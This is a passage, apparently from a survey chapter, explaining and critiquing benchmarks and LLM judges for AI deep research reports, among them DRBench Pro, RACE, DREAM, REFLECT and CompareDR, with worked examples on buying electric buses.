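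Two LLM judges agreed on 85 percent of the checks, and their rankings of the ten models had a tau of 0.87. One judge was stricter and scored reports 8 points lower on average. When the researchers deleted every passage that answered a particular question, the average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other.

There is less evidence that the lists and verdicts match what experts think. Only the first author, a finance graduate student, checked them by hand. The first author agreed with one judge on 74 percent of 300 verdicts and with the other on 72 percent, though the sample was chosen to include many verdicts on which the judges disagreed. The first author also rated 78 percent of the matches between the experts' original questions and the combined ones as fully faithful.

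Reuse has been tried only in finance, where institutions publish many reports on similar subjects. A new type would need its own collection, and for an unusual question there may not be enough expert reports to learn from.

The lists also measure only whether an analysis is present, not whether it is right, so reports B and C would get the same score. RubricAtlas uses ten separate general rules to look for faulty arguments, such as wrong calculations and overstated claims. The two judges' median agreement (kappa) on these rules was only 0.16, compared with 0.71 for the checks. The researchers suggest that under a general rule each judge has to decide what counts as "overstated", whereas a check spells out its conditions. Criterion 1 in the bus example is also specific, since it tells the judge to compare the recommendation with the cost figures, but somebody has to write it for that question.

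## Coverage that takes account of structure and logic

Key point recall measured against a flat list can't distinguish a report that gives ten subjects a sentence each from one that follows a single subject through ten steps. If each report covers ten points on the list, they get the same score. But a city whose electric buses keep running out of power in January might prefer the second report if its subject is winter range.

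### Breadth and depth scores

*DRBench Pro* takes its expected content from Wikipedia. It starts from one article, such as the one on roguelike computer games, and follows links for up to three steps. Claude Opus 4.8 chooses up to 50 links from the starting article and up to five from each later one. Every article except the first has exactly one parent, so the articles form a tree. The model then picks ten main branches that fit together and writes a research question about them without listing the articles they contain. The benchmark has 144 questions, built from 48 starting articles.

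Each link in the tree becomes one criterion. In the roguelike tree, one chain of three criteria requires the report to state that the game Rogue gave the genre its name, that a character who dies in Rogue is lost for good, and that some players cheat by restoring a saved copy. Questions have 306 criteria on average, and the tested systems receive only the question.

An LLM judge decides which criteria the report covers, and a program then works from the ends of the branches back toward the start. For a criterion with others beneath it, x is 1 if the report covers it and 0 if it doesn't:

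- breadth = 0.6 × x + 0.4 × the average breadth of the criteria directly beneath it
- depth = 0.25 × x + 0.75 × g × the ranked average depth of the criteria directly beneath it, where g is 1 if the report covers the criterion and 0.75 if it doesn't

At the end of a branch, breadth and depth both equal x. The ranked average gives the highest value a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, then divides the weighted sum by the total weight. One well-developed line therefore counts for more than several weak ones. The factor g reduces the credit for anything beyond a missing step.

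For the whole report, breadth is the plain average over the main branches, depth is the ranked average, and the overall score is √(breadth × depth).

Suppose a small tree for the bus question has three branches with three criteria each:

- range: cold weather shortens it → cabin heating causes much of the loss → some operators fit fuel-burning heaters
- charging: the depot needs chargers → the chargers need a larger grid connection → the connection can take years
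- purchase cost: electric buses cost more → the battery explains much of the difference → battery prices are falling

Three reports that each cover three of the nine criteria would score as follows:

| | Flat recall | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: the first criterion in every branch | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Deep: all three criteria on range | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
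| Mixed: the first and third on range, the first on charging | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

In the wide report, each branch has a breadth of 0.6 and a depth of 0.25, so the report's averages are the same. In the deep report, the range branch scores 1 on both measures and the other two branches score 0. The report's breadth is therefore 1 ÷ 3, and its depth is (1 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 0) ÷ 1.75 = 0.57. In the mixed report, the missing step about cabin heating lowers the depth of the range branch from 1 to 0.67. The mixed report still comes first overall because multiplying breadth by depth favors reports whose two scores are balanced.

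Balance matters even more in a tree of the benchmark's real size, with ten main branches and 310 criteria. A report that covers only the first criterion in each branch would again have a breadth of 0.60, a depth of 0.25 and an overall score of 0.39. Another report might cover ten criteria within one branch: the first, two beneath it and seven beneath those. Its depth would be higher, at 0.40, because it follows one line of inquiry to its end, but its breadth would be 0.07 and its overall score 0.17. The shallower report's overall score is more than twice as high, so anyone who cares about depth has to look at the depth score separately.

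### Agreement with expert ratings

The benchmark's developers checked the scores against human ratings of 72 reports that six AI systems wrote on 12 questions. For each question, three annotators with PhD-level training rated all six reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality, without seeing the systems' names or the automatic scores. The table shows how well several ways of adding up the same verdicts matched the annotators' ranking of the six reports, averaged over the questions.

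| Annotators' rating | Score | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Overall score | 0.751 |
| | Average recall of the three levels of the tree | 0.615 |
| | Flat recall | 0.508 |
| Breadth | Breadth score | 0.696 |
| | Share of branches with any criterion covered | 0.533 |
| Depth | Depth score | 0.727 |
| | Recall of third-level criteria only | 0.488 |

A tau of 0.751 means that, if ties are ignored, the structured score orders about 88 percent of report pairs as the annotators do, compared with about 75 percent for flat recall. With 15 pairs per question, the structured score agrees with the annotators on roughly two more pairs than flat recall does.

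That is a real improvement, but the comparison makes flat lists look worse than they usually are. About 80 percent of the criteria in these trees are at the third level, so flat recall mostly measures whether a report mentions distant details. A human-checked list of seven key points wouldn't have this problem. Just weighting the three levels equally closes almost half the gap between flat recall and the overall score.

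The evidence is also limited, because it covers only twelve questions, the paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and it doesn't report whether the researchers chose the weights before they saw the ratings. Small changes to the weights barely affected the ranking of the 16 systems in the main test, so the exact values probably matter little for comparing systems.

### What the two scores show about systems

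Claude Opus 5 led the main test with an overall score of 57.0 percent, ahead of Grok 4.5 with 51.0 and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research with 49.4. Perplexity's deep research system scored 46.1. Its reports were about five times as long as Grok's, but they scored nine points lower on breadth and only slightly higher on depth (54.1 compared with 53.7).

The contrast was sharper on a question about the career of Lew Grade, a British television and film producer. Perplexity and Grok had similar overall scores, 38.8 and 40.3, but Perplexity scored 27 for breadth and 55 for depth, while Grok scored 54 and 30. Grok's report would better suit a reader who wanted an overview, and Perplexity's would better suit one who wanted to understand a few parts of Grade's career thoroughly.

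Models leave some of the detail they retrieve out of their reports. The researchers had seven models answer 24 questions using the same copy of Wikipedia, then applied the criteria to both the material each model retrieved and its report. About 47 percent of the criteria that the retrieved material fully covered were missing from the reports. Depending on the model, reports kept 66 to 90 percent of the first-level criteria but only 16 to 46 percent of the third-level ones. Not all of this loss is a fault, because a writer with limited space would also cut such details.

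### Conclusions that rest on facts

*Super Research* (Dong, You and colleagues, 2026) includes both facts about a subject and judgments drawn from them, whereas a tree of encyclopedia links contains only the facts. Its benchmark has 300 questions, some with no settled answer, on subjects such as medicine, engineering and finance. AI agents research each question, sometimes taking 100 or more search steps, and a language model extracts facts from their findings. Experts and the model then build a graph in which each overall conclusion rests on insights and each insight rests on facts.

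A fact has a weight of 1. An insight or conclusion has a weight of 1 plus the highest weight among the items that directly support it, so its weight grows with the length of the longest chain beneath it. A small graph for the bus question might contain:

- two facts: electric buses cost more to buy, and they cost less to run (weight 1 each)
- an insight: they are cheaper over their lifetime (weight 2)
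- a conclusion: the city should replace its diesel buses (weight 3)

Coverage is the total weight of the items found in the report, divided by the total weight of all items in the graph, times 100. The formula as printed uses the found items in both the numerator and the denominator, which would give every report with at least one match a score of 100. The text beneath it defines the set of all items, whose total weight is clearly the intended denominator.

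In the bus example, the total weight is 7. A report with only the two facts scores 29, while one that states only the conclusion scores 43. The weighting therefore gives credit for a conclusion even when the report gives no reasons for it.

A separate score, logical consistency, is meant to correct this. It measures the share of all conclusions in the graph that the report both states and supports with an unbroken chain down to a fact. The printed formula multiplies the share of the graph's conclusions that appear in the report by the share of those that have such a chain, and this gives the same result because the number of conclusions found in the report cancels out.

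Dong and colleagues tested 12 systems that were available at the start of 2026. The table shows four of them:

| | Overall | Coverage | Facts found | Insights found | Conclusions found | Logical consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 28.6 | 33.2 | 27.9 | 38.6 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 27.0 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 32.5 | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 20.7 | 31.7 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
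| o3 Deep Research | 22.0 | 23.4 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 19.7 | 19.9 |

The overall score is the average of coverage, logical consistency and two other scores. One is the share of exam questions a model can answer from the report alone. The other measures whether the report gives opposing positions about as much support as the graph does.

The figures reported by Dong and colleagues suggest that the systems scored low on logical consistency because their reports didn't contain the conclusions in the graph, though Dong and colleagues interpret the low scores as a bottleneck in reasoning. For all 12 systems, logical consistency is within one point of the share of conclusions found, so nearly every conclusion that appeared in a report must also have counted as supported. The requirement of an unbroken chain therefore lowered the scores very little. Logical consistency is also slightly higher than the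 share of conclusions found for every system, which the formula doesn't allow, so the two columns can't come from exactly the same calculation.

All 12 systems also found a larger share of the insights than of the facts. The systems may be better at interpretation than at detail, but general statements may also be easier for a judge to match than specific figures.

The researchers tested whether the graph scores respond to small changes by having a language model edit 120 reports, either removing one to three facts from each or inserting one to three facts from the graph that the report lacked. The graph scores moved in the right direction in 57 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the score and the kind of change. Scores from an LLM judge that rated the reports from 0 to 10 without the graph moved in the right direction in only 15 to 22 percent.

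An unchanged score counted as a failure, so the judge probably gave most reports the same score as before rather than a wrong one. The graph scores had an advantage because the inserted facts came from the graph. Even so, the graph scores missed at least a fifth of the changes. Some of these misses may be harmless, because the instruction for removing facts didn't specify which ones, and the model may have deleted facts that weren't in the graph.

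### The structure is a choice

The makers of a benchmark decide which chains exist, and a different structure can change the result. Claude Opus 4.8 built the trees in *DRBench Pro*, and another Claude model came first. To test whether this mattered, the researchers had Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, rebuild the trees, questions and criteria for ten cases, and rescored four systems:

| | Trees built by Claude | Trees built by Kimi |
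|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7 | 34.2 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1 | 25.8 |

The order stayed the same, but Claude's lead over Grok fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are too few to show whether Claude had benefited from criteria written by a related model. A score of 57 percent doesn't mean that the report contains 57 percent of what matters about a subject, since the same model lost almost 17 points when a different program chose the content.

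A report doesn't lose points for arranging its sections differently from the tree, because the judge accepts a fact wherever it appears. But as with a flat list, content that isn't in the tree earns nothing. If the tree has branches only for range, charging and cost, a bus report would get little credit for working out how the hills on each route affect the battery each bus needs.

The selected content isn't always necessary either. One criterion in the roguelike tree is about the numerical seeds that a program can use to generate a large game world. The researchers call this an optional technical extension, but a report that omits it still loses credit. Each article can also have only one place in the tree. Battery size affects the range, price and charging time of a bus, but a tree can place it under only one of these.

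The two benchmarks rank some systems differently. o3 Deep Research has a higher overall score than Perplexity's deep research system in *DRBench Pro*, but lower coverage in the test by Dong and colleagues. The benchmarks use different questions and structures, so neither ranking is necessarily wrong.

A graph that contains conclusions, like a rubric criterion that states the answer, can penalize a report that reaches a different but defensible conclusion. Such a report misses the items with the highest weights in the graph.

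The automatic trees have one advantage, their low price. Building them cost about $11 per question in model fees, and judging a report costs about 27 cents. At that price, evaluators could build several trees for each question with different models and see how much the scores vary with the choice of content, though all the trees would still come from Wikipedia.

### The logic of the report itself

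*ReportLogic* avoids the choice of content by examining only the report's own argument. It doesn't check whether the facts are true or complete. It asks whether a reader can trace the argument, understand each step and verify the conclusions, and it divides this into eight qualities:

| Layer | Qualities |
|---|---|
| Organization | a clear position that answers the question; sections that each contribute to it; figures and definitions that don't contradict each other |
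| Explanation | new concepts introduced before they are used; explicit links between neighboring passages |
| Argument | enough relevant evidence; stated reasons why the evidence supports the conclusion; limits and counterarguments |

The method compares two reports on the same question. For each quality, a language model reads both reports, writes a specific question about them, indicates which passages to check, and gives an example of a good answer and a bad one. Three trained annotators then choose the better report or declare a tie, and the majority decides. The reports came from four ordinary language models that had received web search results, not from commercial deep research systems.

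Annotators agreed much more on which report was better when they had written criteria. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.37 without any criteria, 0.67 with general definitions of the eight qualities and 0.71 with the specific questions, so the definitions provided most of the gain. Even with the specific questions, agreement on whether a report contradicts itself was only 0.42. A reader may have to compare figures many pages apart to find a contradiction, so one annotator can easily miss what another notices.

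The researchers also trained a judge model, LogicJudge, on comparisons where three leading models had agreed. It chose the same report as the annotators in 73 to 75 percent of cases, depending on where the questions came from. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two reports was reversed. LogicJudge did better than all 16 general models in the test, but on the questions from deep research benchmarks, it agreed with the annotators on only one more of the 102 comparisons than Qwen3-Max did.

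Fluent writing often hid the faults in the weaker reports. A report on income in China divided households into nine groups whose stated sizes add up to at least 106 percent. A report on whether to leave a job for a fully funded PhD described the financial risks in one paragraph and the career benefits in the next, but never explained how to weigh them against each other. A market report claimed that growth in the biomedical industry increases demand for devices that break open cells, but didn't explain why it would lead laboratories to buy more of them. Checking individual facts would probably miss all three faults.

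LogicJudge's comparisons of reports by 16 models suggest that logical quality depends on more than one ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro did relatively well on organization and explanation, while o3 and GPT-5 did better on argument. Models that spent longer reasoning before writing didn't reliably produce more logical reports.

Judges also have weaknesses. The researchers altered 300 reports, either by damaging one logical quality or by changing only the presentation. Padding a report with repeated statements most consistently made judges prefer it, and this worked on LogicJudge too. OpenAI's o3 often failed to penalize reports with a link in the reasoning removed. The researchers suggest that a model trained to reason may supply the missing link itself, so the argument appears complete. An expert reader could do the same, but a city official with no knowledge of buses couldn't.

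### The recommendation in bus report C

Bus report C recommends keeping the diesel buses although its own figures show that electric ones are cheaper. *DRBench Pro* would not detect this contradiction because its criteria are facts about related subjects. Reports B and C contain the same facts, so they would score the same on breadth and on depth.

The graph of Dong and colleagues would distinguish the reports only if it included the right conclusion. In the small bus graph, report B scores 100 for coverage. If report C states that electric buses are cheaper over their lifetime, it contains everything except the conclusion and scores 57. But a report with the same facts and no recommendation would also score 57, although it is less misleading. The logical consistency score doesn't detect the contradiction either, because it covers only the conclusions in the graph, not the one that report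 C draws.

*ReportLogic* is the only one of the three designed to detect the fault itself. A judge comparing the two reports should prefer B because C contradicts its own figures and gives no reason for choosing the more expensive option. The judge doesn't need to know which buses the city should buy. It could still miss the fault, though. Annotators agreed least about contradictions, and a judge that supplies missing reasons might assume that C rejected electric buses because of their winter range.

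A recommendation that follows from invented prices would also pass under this method. Report A might also score higher than report C because its recommendation fits its figures, even though it omits three of the five key points.

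## Do the scores fall when a report is made worse on purpose?

One way to test a score is to take a report, damage one quality, leave the rest alone, and score both versions. If the score measures that quality, the damaged version should score lower. Nobody has to judge which version is better, because one was made worse on purpose.

Bus reports B and C are such a pair. The contradiction in report C's recommendation doesn't lower its FActScore or key point recall, but it does lower its score on the rubric with criteria about the recommendation.

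A good test also includes harmless changes, such as paraphrases, that should not affect the score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for LLM judges, uses both kinds of change. Without the harmless ones, a judge whose scores vary at random can look sensitive to the damage, because it will give about half of all damaged reports a lower score.

Testing scores by making texts worse on purpose predates deep research systems. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted errors in texts and checked whether the scores fell by an appropriate amount. Scores from MAUVE, which measures how closely machine-written texts resemble human ones, barely changed when the errors were at the beginning or in the middle of a text. Several tests from 2026 apply the same method to research reports, most often to examine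 the RACE score.

### RACE: grading against a reference report

RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation) grades the quality of a whole report in DeepResearch Bench, while FACT checks the report's citations. Du and colleagues designed it in four steps:

1. A language model decides how much each of four dimensions should count for the task: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and a program averages the weights.
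2. The model writes criteria for each dimension that suit the task, and gives each criterion a weight.
3. A judge, originally Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the report together with a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion. A program removes the report's citations beforehand, because long ones can disturb the judge.
4. A program adds up the weighted scores. If T is the total for the report and R the total for the reference, the RACE score is 100 × T ÷ (T + R).

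A score of 50 therefore means the report is as good as the reference. Du and colleagues introduced references because judges tended to give every report a high score when they read it alone. They took the references from Gemini's deep research system in April 2025. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* still used those references in September 2026, though with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

The formula makes differences between reports look smaller than they are. Suppose the judge gives bus report B and the reference 8 out of 10 on everything, so B scores 50. For report C, the judge lowers the insight score to 5 because of the contradiction. If insight has a weight of 0.3, C's total falls from 8 to 7.1, or by 11 percent, but its RACE score falls only from 50 to 47, or by 6 percent. The four commercial systems in the original results scored between 40.2 and 48.9, so a loss of three points is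 about a third of the gap between the highest and lowest.

The judge has no search engine, so it can use only the task, the criteria, the two reports and what it learned in training.

### Reports with old information

*DREAM* uses an agent to turn current web evidence into a list of questions that a report should answer. It includes three tests on deliberately damaged reports, each comparing one of DREAM's own scores with a score from DeepResearch Bench.

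The test of outdated information used 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. An open-source research agent answered each question three times: once using anything available in December 2025, once with a cutoff of January 1, 2025, and once with a cutoff of January 1, 2024. For each cutoff, the researchers removed search results published after that date and told the agent to respect it.

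| | Current | January 2025 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| RACE, insight | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |
| DREAM, key-information coverage | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |

On average, reports that were almost a year out of date scored no lower for comprehensiveness, but two odd results distort these averages. On a question about the US Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, the score rose from 48 for the current report to 79 for the January 2025 version. On a question about the civil war in Sudan, the January 2024 version scored exactly 0, which looks more like a failed run than a judgment of the report. Without these two questions, the averages fall from 50.2 to 48.5 to 45.2 as the reports get older, so RACE is sensitive to age, but only weakly.

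The results for individual questions are better evidence than the averages. The January 2025 version scored higher for comprehensiveness than the current one on 10 of the 20 questions, as often as expected by chance. On one of these, about the current pope, it scored 53.8 and the current report scored 48.3, even though a report written from January 2025 sources can't mention that Leo XIV was elected that May. DREAM's coverage score was lower for the January 2025 version on 18 of the 20 questions, and on the pope question it fell from 64 to 0.

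Most of the difference comes from the criteria. For TikTok, RACE checked whether the report gave the deadline for selling the US business and explained how it could be extended. A report with an expired deadline can meet that criterion, because the judge doesn't have the right date. DREAM checked whether the report gave the deadline as January 23, 2026.

The test's design partly explains the large fall in DREAM's score. Its questions came from current web pages, but the researchers had barred the agent from reading anything recent when it wrote the older versions, so those reports were almost certain to fail questions about the past year. The result confirms that the method detects missing news, but it doesn't show how much that news matters to the answer. The agent also wrote the three versions in separate runs, so they may differ in more than age, which may explain some of the swings in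 RACE scores.

### Fluent reports with faulty reasoning

For the second test, the researchers chose ten questions that need careful analysis, such as how a 10 percent price cut would affect an online shop's sales next month. The agent wrote a sound report and a deliberately flawed one on each question, using the same sources for both. The flawed report was equally fluent, but its flaws included circular arguments, false comparisons, selective evidence and unsupported causal claims.

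On average, RACE scores were about 9 percent lower for the flawed reports, but several flawed reports scored higher than their sound counterparts. DREAM's score for reasoning quality was about 40 percent lower.

To produce that score, an agent first writes difficult questions about the subject, each with a plan for checking how the report deals with it. A second agent finds the relevant reasoning in the report, looks for outside evidence and compares the two. It starts from 10 points and deducts points for logical gaps, unsupported conclusions and evidence the report leaves out.

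The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the RACE formula compresses differences. If the sound reports were as good as the reference, a 9 percent fall in RACE would correspond to a fall of about 17 percent in the judge's underlying total, which is still much less than 40 percent. Compression also can't explain why some flawed reports scored higher than sound ones, since the formula never changes the order of two reports when the reference's total stays the same.

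DREAM had an advantage here too, because its agent deducts points for unsupported conclusions and ignored evidence, which are close to the flaws the researchers planted. With only ten pairs, one or two unusual reports could also change the averages noticeably.

### False claims with matching citations

FACT accepts a false claim if the cited page contains the same error. *DREAM* therefore distinguishes citation faithfulness (whether a claim agrees with the cited page) from factual correctness (whether the claim is true).

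The third test used 15 pairs of claims. In each pair, one claim was true and cited a reliable source, and the other was false but cited a page that supported it. For example, one such page recommends changing a car's oil every 3,000 miles, although modern cars with synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000. The researchers replaced a growing share of the true claims with false ones. FACT stayed near 100 percent even when every claim was false, while DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion as the share of false claims rose.

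DREAM's factuality score ignores the report's citations. A language model picks the 30 most important factual claims and writes neutral search queries, such as "current inflation rate" instead of "inflation dropped to 2%", so that the search can also find evidence against the claim. It then goes through the results twice, once for support and once for contradictions. The score is:

- factuality = (supported claims + 0.5 × partially supported claims) ÷ (supported + partially supported + contradicted claims)

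DREAM excludes claims that lack enough evidence either way. If a report has 18 supported claims, 4 partially supported, 2 contradicted and 6 without enough evidence, it scores (18 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 24 = 0.83. FActScore would count the last six as failures. DREAM's rule is fairer to claims that are hard to look up, but it doesn't penalize a system for inventing details that nobody can check.

FACT's result follows from the design of the test, because the researchers chose pages that supported the false claims.

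The result for DREAM is less informative than it looks. Both methods received the claims directly rather than in reports, so the test skipped choosing which claims to check. Many of the false claims are also famous myths, such as a flat Earth, staged moon landings and people using only 10 percent of their brains. Pages that refute them are easy to find, and a language model could probably reject them from memory. A less familiar error, such as a wrong price for a bus charger, would be much harder to catch.

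In some pairs, both statements could be correct. In one, the "false" claim is that about 46 percent of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity, and the "true" claim is that illicit activity makes up less than 1 percent of cryptocurrency transaction volume. These percentages measure different quantities.

### A judge that can search

*DREAM* proposes "capability parity" as a remedy, meaning that an evaluator should have similar abilities to the system it evaluates, including search. A judge that has never seen the new deadline can't tell that the one in a report is out of date, however carefully it reads.

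DREAM uses search only in the steps where it should help. An agent with search writes the questions about coverage and reasoning, and checks the reasoning. A language model without search scores the report on the coverage questions and on writing quality. People rated the coverage questions for relevance, clarity and ease of checking. Questions from an agent with search averaged 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for an agent without search and 0.79 for a single prompt.

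Searching makes evaluation slower and more expensive, and search results can mislead the judge. Extra material doesn't always help. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges that looked for errors in news summaries. Giving them the original article made them more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82 percent of that gain. With only the reference summary, they did no better than when they saw only the text they were judging.

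News summaries are much simpler than research reports because everything in them should come from one article. But the finding still raises a concern about RACE, whose judge receives a reference report and no sources. It also suggests that search can't replace the cited pages, which the judge needs to check whether a report represents its sources fairly. Checking whether a claim is true requires evidence from elsewhere.

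### REFLECT: one small fault at a time

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested the judges themselves instead of one benchmark's scores. Their test set, REFLECT, has 472 pairs, each made up of an original and a copy with one planted fault. In 272 pairs, the fault is in the record of the agent's work. For example, the agent repeats an earlier search, ignores a condition that the user set, or attributes a claim to the wrong source. In the other 200 pairs, the fault is in the final report:

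| Fault | Pairs | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | 28 | shortens the explanation of how a financial model works to a general summary |
| Topical misalignment | 30 | moves from universities' readiness for online teaching to the design of teaching software |
| Wrong citation | 26 | swaps the numbers of two citations |
| Missing evidence | 28 | replaces specific links between development goals with a vague statement that they are connected |
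| Fabrication | 29 | changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound |
| Poor expression | 30 | changes "admits" to "admit" |
| Incoherence | 29 | recommends each of two traffic models for the situation that suits the other |

A language model made each edit and changed only the chosen passage. Two annotators then confirmed that the copy contained the intended fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other major problem.

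Fourteen judges scored the originals and the copies separately. A judge detected a fault only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table shows the percentage of faults in final reports that five of the judges detected when they read the whole report:

| Judge | Coverage and topic | Facts, evidence and citations | Expression | Coherence | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 39.7 | 51.8 | 43.3 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
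| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 65.5 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.7 | 33.7 | 36.7 | 48.3 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3 | 37.3 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4 | 30.1 | 23.3 | 31.0 | 32.5 |

Every judge detected fewer than half of the faults in the reports. The best detection rates on the agents' records were similar, at 45.7 percent for faults in reasoning and 54.5 percent for faults in tool use. Newer models may do better, but stronger models don't always detect more faults. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, detected more faults in reports than GPT-5.4 did.

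These figures count equal scores as misses, and a judge that marks a long report on a coarse scale will often give both versions the same score. A miss therefore doesn't mean that the judge preferred the damaged report. The edit test by Dong and colleagues also counted equal scores as misses, and their plain LLM judge also rarely lowered its score.

An unchanged score is sometimes right. One missing "s" in a report of several thousand words shouldn't lower its mark from 4 to 3. The swapped chemical matters more, because it could lead a farmer to buy the wrong fertilizer. REFLECT counts both misses equally, so its overall percentages combine harmless misses with dangerous ones.

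Judges detected more faults when they graded short passages than when they graded whole reports. With a rubric, the share of faults detected rose from 38.0 to 55.3 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 32.5 to 56.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wang and colleagues explain that grading short passages makes the damaged one directly visible. In practice, an evaluator doesn't know which passage is faulty and would have to grade all of them, which takes more work and gives the judge more chances to flag something harmless.

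Grading passage by passage helped most with missing evidence, incomplete coverage and poor expression, but judges were better at detecting that a report had drifted off topic when they read the whole text. Report C's contradiction would likewise be hard to detect from single passages.

REFLECT also tests a common use of judges, picking the best of several drafts. The judge had to score the original above all of its four to seven damaged versions. Its accuracy fell, most for the agents' records and less for final reports.

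### CompareDR: better, worse and equivalent versions

REFLECT has no harmless edits, so it can't distinguish a sensitive judge from an erratic one. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) included such edits in *CompareDR*. They took one report on each of 40 tasks and planned three revisions of it, one better, one worse and one different but equally good. Three people reviewed the plans, an AI agent rewrote the reports, and people confirmed that each revision had turned out as intended. One of the 120 revisions lacks a score from one of the methods, which leaves 119.

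In CompareDR's own method, a judge first marks each report alone against fixed criteria, mainly for whether it meets the task's requirements. The judge then compares reports in pairs, mainly for reasoning, synthesis and readability. For most of these comparisons, it uses a map of each report's claims with links to the passages that contain them. It can also check important claims on the web. It makes each comparison twice, reversing the order of the reports the second time.

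To measure how much the comparisons contribute, Wu and colleagues converted them into marks from 1 to 5 for single reports, using the same judge model. They also tested RACE and the original scoring method of each task's benchmark. The table shows how many revisions each method classified correctly and its macro-F1 over the three verdicts.

| Method | Better | Worse | Equivalent | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
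| CompareDR | 32 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 26 of 39 | 64.2 |
| Same criteria, reports scored singly | 6 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 29 of 39 | 37.8 |
| RACE | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 17 of 39 | 40.8 |
| Original benchmark methods | 21 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 6 of 39 | 34.1 |

CompareDR leads clearly overall, mainly because it is better at identifying improved revisions. It detected only 19 of the 40 reports that had become worse, one fewer than RACE. On this evidence, the more elaborate method is no better at detecting a drop in quality.

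The equivalent revisions also show how noisy RACE is. Wu and colleagues treated two RACE scores as equal if they differed by no more than 0.3 points, the threshold that gave RACE its best macro-F1. Even so, the scores of 22 of the 39 equivalent revisions changed by more than that. Some of the drops in RACE scores for damaged reports may therefore have been due to chance.

All four methods were tested on the same 119 revisions used to choose their thresholds, so they could do worse on new reports.

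Breaking the results down by quality narrows the claim further. When Wu and colleagues looked only at the score for the quality that a revision was meant to change or preserve, CompareDR was right in 70 of 123 cases and single scoring in 50. Most of that gap came from readability, where CompareDR was right in 21 of 25 cases and single scoring in 6. Without readability, the figures are 49 and 44 of 98. On evidence, single scoring was slightly ahead, with 9 of 18 against 8.

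Comparison may help so much with readability because few people or models can rate a text's clarity from 1 to 5, but a clumsy paragraph is easy to spot beside a clear one. The test also suits comparison because a revised report shares most of its text with the original, which is not true of two reports by different systems. The revisions also mostly kept the original facts and topics, so the test reveals little about detecting false claims or omissions.

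Wu and colleagues also compared their method, CompareDR, with the choices of a single reviewer from the project team on pairs of reports by different systems. CompareDR agreed with the reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs (86.25 percent). GPT-5.5 agreed on 67 when it simply read both reports and chose one, a difference small enough to be chance. The reviewer considered seven pairs equal, and CompareDR identified none of them as ties.

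The judge's agreement with the reviewer was exactly the same whether or not it used what it had found on the web. This may understate the value of searching, because the reviewer chose between the two reports based on the question, the reports themselves and definitions of the qualities. If the reviewer didn't look up the claims, finding a false one would not raise the judge's agreement and might even lower it.

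### Planted faults and natural ones

All of these results are imprecise because the samples are small. CompareDR's 19 of 40 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 33 to 63 percent. DREAM bases its conclusions about reasoning on 10 pairs of reports and its conclusions about factual errors on 15 pairs of claims.

The DREAM and CompareDR teams also tested their own methods against older ones. They chose how to damage the reports, and both methods check for the kinds of differences that their tests contain. The results may still be right, and Wu and colleagues published figures that weaken their own case. But an independent team might have chosen errors that DREAM's agent can't find either, such as a false claim repeated across the web. REFLECT is more neutral in this respect, because Wang and colleagues had no rival scoring method to promote.

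Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. REFLECT's edits are small and confined to one passage, whereas the natural errors that Wang and colleagues collected were often large and spread across the report. One report on Canada's policy on autonomous weapons began sensibly but later broke down into strings of repeated words. Another was supposed to compare how countries in Europe, Asia and the Americas became rich after 1945, but discussed almost nothing except West Germany and Japan. A judge could notice both of these faults and still miss a swapped citation. Even a judge that catches every planted contradiction could miss a plausible argument that rests on poorly chosen sources, since no single passage would be wrong.

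The alternative is to use reports with their natural faults, but then someone has to decide which is better. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 160 pairs of reports of similar length by different systems, along with some larger groups. GPT-4.1 picked the better report in 92 percent of the pairs, a far higher rate than any judge achieved on REFLECT.

This isn't a fair comparison, because a judge had to choose between two different reports instead of scoring two nearly identical ones separately. The labels are also less certain. Liu and colleagues took them from the scoring methods of two existing benchmarks, one of them RACE, and used people mainly to remove pairs where the automatic verdict clearly conflicted with human judgment. They also found that judges had trouble with reports that require up-to-date knowledge. Where the labels come from RACE, a judge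 that overlooks an expired deadline, as RACE does, would count as accurate.

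## Do the scores agree with experts who read the reports?

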